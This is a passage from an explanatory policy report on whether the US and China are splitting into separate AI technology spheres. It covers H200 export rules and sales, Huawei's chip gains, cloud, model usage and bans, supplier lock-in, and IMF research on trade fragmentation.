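- its total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of what it has shipped to customers in the United States
- the sale will not delay any American order
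- the buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorized users from reaching the chips over a network
- an independent American laboratory will test samples in the United States before export

If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, for example, it could send up to 500,000 to China. That limit will barely rise, because American customers are now buying newer chips.

The policy covers only exports from the United States. Chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial, so Nvidia had to bring its chips to the United States first. Importing them let the government collect a 25% tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows tariffs on imports.

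Deliveries were slow to start. In July 2026 Kessler said that H200s had begun to reach China in very small numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (Nvidia stops selling H200 chips to China) (2026). The chips brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter to July 26, or under $890 million, and Nvidia said it had not sold all the chips it had licenses for. It also told investors that it was hard to offer a competitive product that both the US and Chinese governments would approve.

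Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 25, out of Nvidia's reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion. On November 17 Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, returned as chief executive six days later, so the halt may not last.

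At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the two quarters' sales come to at most about 110,000 H200s. That is about an eighth of Huawei's output for 2026, measured in H100s, and less than a quarter of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China in 2025. Supporters of the controls had feared much larger sales. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That comparison is consistent with Epoch AI's production estimates, but actual sales were less than 4% of the three million.

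### Do American controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that American export controls handed the Chinese market to Huawei. He told AP that Nvidia had about 95% of that market before the controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026), and he has since called its Chinese competitors "giants". Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing would have replaced Nvidia anyway, and that every year without enough chips slows Chinese AI.

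#### Investment

Chinese investment in chips was growing before Washington imposed controls on AI chips and rose further afterward. This fits both the view that US controls push China toward self-reliance and the view that Beijing was already committed to it. China's national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. Only the third round followed the AI chip controls, but the second came a few months after Washington put Huawei on the Entity List, so the 2019 increase may have been partly a response to US restrictions.

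Chinese manufacturers seem to be investing most urgently where export controls have left them short or where they can still buy the tools. CXMT is multiplying its production of high-bandwidth memory just after the United States restricted foreign supplies, though a worldwide memory shortage would have encouraged it to expand in any case. Besi, a Dutch maker of machines for stacking chips, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year.

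#### Orders

Huang's argument implies that Chinese companies would return to Nvidia if Washington let them, and that Huawei would lose business. Washington has now allowed sales twice, first of the H20 and then of the H200, and both times Beijing held buyers back. Huawei sells all the chips it can make, according to Xu, who also said that by the company's own count Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China. For now, David Sacks's hope that H200 sales would deprive Huawei of revenue therefore looks mistaken.

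That supports the view that Beijing would pursue self-reliance regardless of US controls, but does not prove it. By 2025 Chinese officials had seen Washington cut off three generations of chips, and Xu cited unreliable supply as a reason self-sufficiency was inevitable. Nobody can know what Beijing would have done without the controls, but it might have favored domestic chips more slowly and let private companies keep buying from Nvidia.

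Private Chinese companies still want American chips. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI predicted that for at least a few years, Chinese developers would prefer to train on Western chips whenever they could get them. The $2.4 billion quarter, the smuggling and the rentals abroad all suggest the prediction has held.

The controls have probably helped Huawei most with software. Developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips have to make Ascend chips work, and they find and fix problems that Huawei's own engineers would miss. Liao said that leading laboratories cared much less about CUDA than they had two years earlier. Huawei could keep this software gain even if Washington lifted every control, so it is the strongest evidence for Huang's side.

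#### Models

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones in 2025, while the United States kept a large advantage in total compute. The United States has kept its compute advantage, but the best Chinese models were still months behind the best American ones in late 2026.

The lag may be growing. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) mentions a gap of up to nine months. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) puts the earlier gap at three to six months and attributes the change to American moves against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers. If the gap widens, the chip controls will be only part of the reason. A lag of nine months is still short for a country with so much less computing power,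 which suggests that Chinese developers have found ways to do more with each chip.

US export controls can speed up China's chip industry while slowing its AI developers. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls' real purpose is to limit China's access to advanced AI, and that restricting chips is only the means. By that standard the controls have worked so far, because China has much less computing power than it would have had with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips. The drawback is that Huawei will be stronger later, and how much that matters depends on whether the next few years are decisive for AI.

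#### Figures to watch through 2028

| Figure | Latest value | Later value that would change the picture |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT's monthly wafer starts for high-bandwidth memory | 30,000 (forecast for the end of 2026) | Well above the 100,000 forecast for the end of 2028 |
| Huawei's yearly output, in H100s | 880,000 | Several million in 2028 without foreign memory |
| Huawei's exports of AI chips | Very small | More than 100,000 a year |
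| Lag of the best Chinese models | Up to nine months, by one projection | Shrinking while China's share of compute stays low |

If China produced large quantities of memory and AI chips, it would be catching up sooner than Epoch AI expects, and large exports would make backfill a realistic possibility. Neither would show what caused the growth, since both sides expect Chinese production to rise.

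If Washington and Beijing both allowed H200 sales for a year or more, the results would provide the best evidence of whether restricting sales has driven demand for Chinese chips and investment in them. If Huawei's orders and that investment then fell, Huang would have a good case that the restrictions had been driving them. If they kept growing, self-reliance would look like a policy that American sales cannot undo. Congress may prevent such a test, because the chip measures in the defense bill would make H200 licenses harder to get.

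## How far the world has divided

Two technology spheres exist to the extent that countries get most layers of the AI stack from one power and avoid or are cut off from the other's technology. A country that buys all its AI chips from Nvidia because no one else has any to sell depends on the United States, but it isn't in an American sphere if its companies also run Alibaba's models and rent servers from Tencent.

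By this test, the United States and China were separating in several layers by late 2026, most clearly in AI services. Most other countries were still mixing technology from both when they had a choice, and otherwise relying on American suppliers.

### Chips and chipmaking tools

China is the only large market where American and Chinese AI chips compete in quantity. By the research firm IDC's count, Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million of the roughly 4 million cards supplied there in 2025, or 55%, and Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million (The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*). In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 cards, 44% fewer than a year earlier (China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026)). Its share fell to 34%, compared with 28% for Huawei (TechNode's *Nvidia’s China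 AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026)).

The separation has been fast, but these figures measure it only roughly. IDC's totals count weak and powerful cards equally, so they don't show who supplies most of the computing power. Licensed sales of the H200 were far too small to account for 678,000 cards, so most were presumably weaker models, older stock or chips that arrived through other channels.

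*The Great Decoupling* (Park) reports that the research firm Bernstein expected Nvidia to lose ground even faster, with a share of about 8% in 2026. If the market stays at about 4 million cards a year, Nvidia would finish 2026 with 17% even if it shipped nothing after June. Bernstein may have been measuring revenue rather than cards, but Chinese buyers are evidently reluctant to give up Nvidia. Fortune (2026) describes a survey of 60 Chinese executives in which Nvidia's products remained popular even as companies shifted toward domestic chips.

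Outside China there is hardly any separation to measure, because Huawei exports so few chips. Nearly everyone depends on American designs.

The tools and materials behind the chips are harder to divide. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the layers using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to measure how concentrated a market is:

Index = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

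Each s is one supplier's market share in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten firms scores 1,000. US agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Extreme ultraviolet lithography scores 10,000 because ASML is the only supplier. Advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, scores 8,100, and high-bandwidth memory scores 4,174. For minerals, Akimitsu uses countries' shares instead of companies' and gets 8,100 for rare-earth processing and 9,804 for gallium, both of which China dominates.

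The two powers therefore depend on each other's side of the supply chain for inputs they cannot quickly replace. China has lost access to the best lithography machines and has no equivalent of its own, while American manufacturers still need Chinese minerals. Akimitsu notes that such inputs are a small part of the final product's cost, so a higher price does little harm. The danger is that supply stops altogether, and this risk gives both governments a reason to build substitutes even at a loss.

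### Programming software

Nobody seems to publish comparable usage figures for Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, so the best evidence is what programmers do in public.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counts "forks" on the code-sharing site GitHub, which are copies of a project that developers make to modify. Around major US policy events, weekly forks of the average Chinese language-model project rose by 0.143, against 0.012 for American projects. The researchers interpret this as a turn toward software that Chinese developers can run and adapt without foreign permission. The timing is consistent with that interpretation but doesn't prove it, because the October 2022 chip controls came only weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Chinese developers soon had strong domestic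 models to work on.

The same researchers found that Chinese and American developers adopted each other's open models at similar rates just after release, though growth leveled off sooner among the Americans. Many programmers in both countries also use PyTorch, a free framework that began at Meta, and rely on other software to translate their code for a particular chip. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes Chinese developers turning to "compatibility layers" for domestic chips. These layers let code written for one company's chips run on another's.

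As a result, the US and Chinese spheres are separating close to the hardware but still mix in the software above it. Huawei's own platform makes Chinese companies less dependent on Nvidia, but programmers have less need to choose between the two platforms when the same code runs easily on both.

### Cloud services

Amazon, Microsoft and Google earn 63% of the world's revenue from cloud infrastructure, including ordinary storage and websites, according to Akimitsu. The Oxford researchers who map AI compute searched the customer websites of nine leading providers for AI chips. They found 87 AI hubs run by American companies, 39 run by Chinese companies and six run by European ones, The Decoder reports. The American share is about two-thirds on either measure, though the hub count leaves out local providers outside the nine.

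The American and Chinese home markets are almost completely separate. American cloud companies can operate in China only through Chinese partners, and Chinese providers have little business in the United States. The two countries' providers overlap most in Southeast Asia. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all opened or announced cloud regions in Indonesia and Singapore, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). Alibaba also has data centers in both countries, so a company in Jakarta can rent from either American or Chinese providers.

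Europe depends on American providers rather than a mix of American and Chinese ones, because it has few Chinese alternatives and its domestic ones are mostly small. The Oxford team's strictest definition of sovereignty requires a data center to be inside the country and run by a domestic operator. According to ITPro, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries meet it. Most of the world therefore rents AI computing power from the United States or China, and many countries rent from both.

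### Models

The model layer looks very different depending on how researchers measure it.

| Measure | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of open-weight models through March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million |
| Use through OpenRouter, July 2026 | 66% | 33% |
| Scientific papers that used one model family, first half of 2026 | About 27% | About 65% |

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and assigned each to the country where its developer is headquartered. Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads in the summer of 2025. By February 2026, they were the basis for 70% of new derivatives, the modified versions that other developers publish.

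Downloads are a weak sign of use, because automated programs fetch the same files repeatedly, while a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it. About three-quarters of the downloads were of small models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for over 80% of the Chinese total. Some large American open models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, did very well for their size.

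OpenRouter is a service through which developers send queries to many companies' models. Akimitsu, who took the July shares from it, warns that it is a single platform. Its customers are probably also unusual, because they have chosen a service that makes switching easy, while large companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider. The Chinese share would be smaller if it were measured by spending instead of usage. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that some customers keep paying several times as much for closed models as open ones cost.

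Neither measure can show whether countries are choosing sides, because neither records where the users are. Dunivin's *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) comes closer to showing this. He searched 21 million scientific articles for the names of AI models, and trained software to separate papers whose authors had used a model from papers that only mentioned one. That left about 157,000 papers. He then examined those relying on a single model family, where the choice best reflects the authors' preferences.

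After adjusting for differences such as research field, Dunivin found that 37.1% of the 2026 papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. The gap is large, but the division is far from complete. Another 15% of the Chinese papers used open-weight models from elsewhere. The rest, nearly half, apparently relied on closed models, and the leading closed families are American.

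Jin and colleagues, by contrast, found that Chinese and American researchers engage with Chinese open models at roughly the same rate. The two studies probably measure different things. Jin and colleagues counted references to models, which include comparisons and background discussion. In Dunivin's data, Qwen appeared in 62% of the 2026 papers that used several model families, so researchers who compare models now routinely include it. Scientists everywhere test Chinese models, but those in China are much more likely to choose one as their main tool.

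The production of AI models is more concentrated than their use. Of the 164 frontier models that Akimitsu counts for 2025, Chinese organizations released 79, American organizations 68, and all others 17. A country that wants to avoid both Chinese and American models therefore has few frontier models to choose from.

#### Bans and blocks

Governments and companies have divided AI services much more sharply than the models behind them. Public chatbots in China need regulators' approval, and the leading American ones are not officially available there. OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they are based. A Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore lost access to Claude, even though Claude remained available to Singaporean companies.

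Restrictions on Chinese services are less consistent. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025, and Taiwan and Australia barred it from government devices the next month. South Korea stopped new downloads for about two months. In the United States, a bill to bar federal agencies from using AI models from China and other adversaries had not passed by August 2026, though the administration ordered civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products that October.

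Most of these measures concern government users or an app that sends personal data to China. They don't stop an Italian company from downloading DeepSeek's weights and running them on site in Milan, where the data can stay in the building. As *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out, chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

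#### American companies on Chinese models, and the reverse

Many products combine American and Chinese technology. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer service agent relied heavily on the Chinese model Qwen. Microsoft and Amazon were offering another Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, to their cloud customers within two weeks of its release. DeepSeek had used Nvidia's H800 chips to train both R1 and V3, the model R1 is built on.

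It is hard to establish how much American companies depend on Chinese models, because the companies have reasons not to disclose it. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies often refer to Chinese models in their papers, but that such models are almost absent from US patents. They suspect that lawyers and compliance departments discourage companies from naming the models. If so, patents understate this dependence, and companies already see a risk in the connection even where no law forbids it.

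### Investment, research and standards

Investment ties between the United States and China have weakened by design. Since January 2025 the US Treasury has barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop certain advanced chips and AI models, and Congress wrote a version of these limits into law that December. Beijing supports its own developers with state-guided investment funds and vouchers for computing power. Neither government has stopped US and Chinese companies from doing business in the same third countries. Kazakhstan's government signed a deal worth up to $10 billion involving Nvidia for a "data center valley", and Chinese direct investment in the country across all industries reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026).

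Research is less divided. The United States and China renewed their agreement on scientific cooperation in December 2024, but limited it to basic research. Papers and open code still circulate freely, and the work of Jin and colleagues suggests that researchers at companies in both countries keep up with each other's models. They found only a modest preference for domestic models.

Technical standards have divided even less. Americans and Chinese sit on the same ISO and IEC committee for international AI standards. Companies also adopt each other's methods informally. Anthropic published its Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to other software, in November 2024, and Alibaba and Baidu were supporting it by the following spring. Such protocols make it easier to replace one company's model with another's. Standards could still diverge, especially for the links between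 chips, where Nvidia and Huawei each promote their own designs.

Diplomatic bodies are the most visible sign of division, but a country's membership in one is weak evidence of whose technology it uses. Kazakhstan joined the American-led Pax Silica coalition in June 2026. Three weeks later, its AI minister was in Shanghai to sign the country up as a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press, "We don't want this binary choice."

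The State Department has since made that position harder to hold by saying that Pax Silica's trusted partners could not also be "substantively engaging" in efforts that promote a rival vision for AI. Washington had not expelled Kazakhstan when the story appeared in October, and the word "substantively" leaves room to tolerate a government that signs but does little. If Washington enforces the condition, membership will become a much better measure of which sphere a country is in.

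### Does buying one power's hardware tie a country to it?

Both sides of the American debate over exports assume that today's sale shapes tomorrow's choices. There are four main ways this could happen.

Software is the best-known obstacle to switching suppliers, since code written for Nvidia's CUDA platform must be adapted before it can run on Huawei's chips. But large developers can manage several platforms. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips, and DeepSeek serves users on Huawei's Ascend 950 after developing earlier models on Nvidia hardware. These companies have excellent engineers and strong reasons to make the effort. A ministry or a mid-sized bank has neither, so smaller customers may find CUDA harder to leave than large ones do, unless they only use finished models and don't work with the code.

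Contracts and accumulated data tie buyers to cloud companies. According to observers quoted in *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (2026), European governments and companies "rarely even manage to switch" from one American supplier to another. This ties them to a company rather than a country, but a customer that cannot move from Amazon to Microsoft is unlikely to move to Alibaba. Law can loosen such ties. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act will forbid cloud companies from charging customers for switching.

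The price gap between open and closed models may be another sign of switching costs. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* treats it that way, but also mentions that some customers want a supplier they can hold accountable, and a downloaded model doesn't come with one. Closed models have also often been better. The gap is therefore an upper limit on what customers pay to avoid switching.

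Trained staff probably tie a country to a platform much as software does. Engineers who learned on Nvidia's systems recommend what they know, and both Nvidia and Huawei run training programs abroad. There is little direct evidence of how much this affects purchases. Engineers can retrain, and a country with a few dozen specialists has less invested in any platform than one with thousands.

Other ties depend on permission that a government can revoke, rather than on a technical obstacle. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

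Such power makes a dependent country cautious about offending Washington, but it also gives that country a reason to prepare to end its dependence. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic hardware, sharing facilities within a region and keeping open-weight models in reserve. Those open-weight models are weaker than the ones they would replace, which would matter to a country that wants AI to help defend its networks. When British and American government testers ran Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a simulated corporate network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack. The leading American models completed 28.5, with their safeguards switched off for the test.

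#### The comparison with 5G

Those who fear lock-in often cite Huawei's mobile network equipment, which has been slow and expensive to remove. In 2020 Britain gave its operators until the end of 2027 to take it out of their 5G networks. Congress set aside about $5 billion to pay small American carriers for removing equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier.

Changing suppliers should be easier for AI chips than for the equipment on mobile masts. An operator may keep a mast's equipment for ten years or more, while a chip loses much of its commercial value in about five, so its buyer soon faces a new choice. A mobile operator has to replace equipment at thousands of scattered sites without cutting off its customers, whereas a data center can install Huawei servers beside its Nvidia ones and move suitable work across gradually. The data center can often keep its models too,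 since open weights can run on either kind of chip after some adaptation.

The comparison works better for complete systems. Nvidia's newest racks and Huawei's large systems each come with their own networking, cooling requirements and management software. A government that builds a data center around one of these designs would have to change much more than the chips to switch suppliers. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI also calls Nvidia a "primary driver and beneficiary" of the idea that countries should own their AI. A government that tries to rely less on foreign cloud companies can end up relying more on one foreign chipmaker.

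#### Buyers that have used both

China is the largest test of whether CUDA alone can keep a market on Nvidia chips. Chinese companies have run Nvidia and Chinese chips side by side for years, and Nvidia's share of new cards there fell by 21 percentage points between 2025 and the first half of 2026. CUDA was not enough to prevent that fall, but it took American export restrictions, pressure from Beijing and an enormous engineering effort to bring it about, and few other countries could repeat that.

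The United Arab Emirates moved the other way. It had bought Huawei equipment but agreed to remove it when Washington made that a condition of getting Nvidia's chips. Malaysia has one 5G network with Swedish equipment and another with Chinese equipment, but fills its data centers with American chips. In these cases, the supply of good chips and pressure from governments mattered more than what the country already owned. The evidence is thin, because hardly any country outside China has bought Huawei's Ascend chips in quantity and then had to decide whether to keep using them.

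### What economists have learned from trade blocs

Economists at the International Monetary Fund have studied whether the whole world economy is dividing, not just AI. One method sorts countries into a bloc closer to the United States, a bloc closer to China and a non-aligned group. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, trade between the two blocs has fallen about 12% more than trade within them. The difference for foreign investment projects is about 20%, according to Air Freight News' *US-China tensions fragmenting trade and investment, IMF finds*.

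Today's division is much milder than the Cold War's. In her 2023 speech *Cold War II?*, Gita Gopinath, then the IMF's second-in-command, said that trade between the opposing blocs fell during the Cold War from around 10–15% of world trade to less than 5%. Trade now equals 60% of world output, compared with 24% then. Non-aligned countries also have bigger economies now, so they can act as "connectors" that buy from one bloc and sell to the other.

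Malaysia's data centers were connectors in this sense until the November 2026 rule, because they used American chips to provide computing power to Chinese customers. Connectors can also make dependence harder to see. If a Chinese company buys through Malaysia what it used to buy directly from the United States, direct trade falls but the company still depends on the United States.

Estimates of the cost depend mostly on how much division the researchers assume:

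- An IMF staff paper from 2023 put the loss at anywhere from 0.2% to 7% of world output, and at 8–12% in some countries if technology also splits (Daily Sabah).
- NERA, an economics consultancy, calculates that current policies cost $213 billion to $307 billion, and that a full break between East and West could cost $6.9 trillion.

World output is somewhat under $120 trillion, so NERA's figures equal about 0.2–0.3% of world output now and about 6% after a full break. The two studies define their scenarios differently, but in both, the world is near the mild end of the range.

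*The global impact of AI*, by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, estimates AI's effect on output using an IMF model of the world economy with a separate sector for industries that use AI heavily. The model scales each region's productivity gains from AI by how many of its jobs AI could affect, how well prepared it is and how much access it has to the technology. In the optimistic scenario, AI raises output over ten years by 5.4% in the United States, 3.0–3.5% in emerging markets and 2.7% in low-income countries. Continued barriers to chips, computing power and data would reduce the gain in emerging and low-income countries other than China by about one percentage point, or roughly a third.

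The researchers assumed the barriers' effect on productivity rather than estimating it from an actual policy such as the diffusion rule. They also expect open models to lower the barriers. Many companies need only a finished model and an internet connection to use AI, so the one-percentage-point loss is best read as the effect of losing AI tools, not of losing the right to import H100s.

*AI in a Fragmenting World* (Eichengreen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) finds that fragmentation slows the spread of AI overall, but that economies which keep links with several partners can capture diverted trade and investment, and can end up better off than if the world had not fragmented. This works only if both powers tolerate such ties, so the State Department's warning to Pax Silica members threatens the strategy that the paper recommends, particularly for the Middle East and its neighbors.

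Scenarios of a complete break also assume that governments can enforce one. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), chip controls assume that officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through other countries and keep restricted customers from renting the same computing power. The controls do not by themselves provide any of these abilities. A good deal of trade could therefore continue despite large formal barriers, at a higher price.

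### Two ways to read the evidence

One argument that talk of spheres is overblown is that few countries pass the test. Only China comes close. Its clouds, services and models are mostly Chinese, but it still bought a third of its new AI cards from Nvidia in early 2026. The United States restricts Chinese technology in government, but its private companies build products on Qwen. No third country in this evidence takes most layers from China while avoiding American technology. Third countries that rely on American chips do so mostly because Huawei has none to spare, and they download Chinese models freely. On this view, the world has a single hardware market led by the United States, a single pool of open models led by China, and a dispute between the two countries, rather than two spheres.

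The opposing case is that the United States and China are increasingly shutting each other out. Nvidia lost more than a third of its share of the Chinese market in about a year. American developers refuse Chinese customers, and US export packages leave out Chinese models. The Chinese government steers companies away from American chips, and each government has kept the other country's AI out of some of its own systems. Much of the current mixing of American and Chinese technology also depends on conditions that could end. Chinese companies may stop publishing the weights of their best models, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max, and countries buy only American chips partly because Huawei cannot yet fill foreign orders. If Chinese supply grows while the US government makes partners choose between the two, countries could split quite quickly. Purchase statistics would be slow to show the split, because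 data centers planned in 2026 will still be opening in 2028.

The first reading better describes third countries today. The second is already close to true of the United States and China in services, investment and government use, and it is becoming true in chips. A Kazakh or Malaysian company can still combine American and Chinese technology, but its freedom to do so depends more on whether Washington and Beijing continue to allow it than on the technology, which mixes easily.
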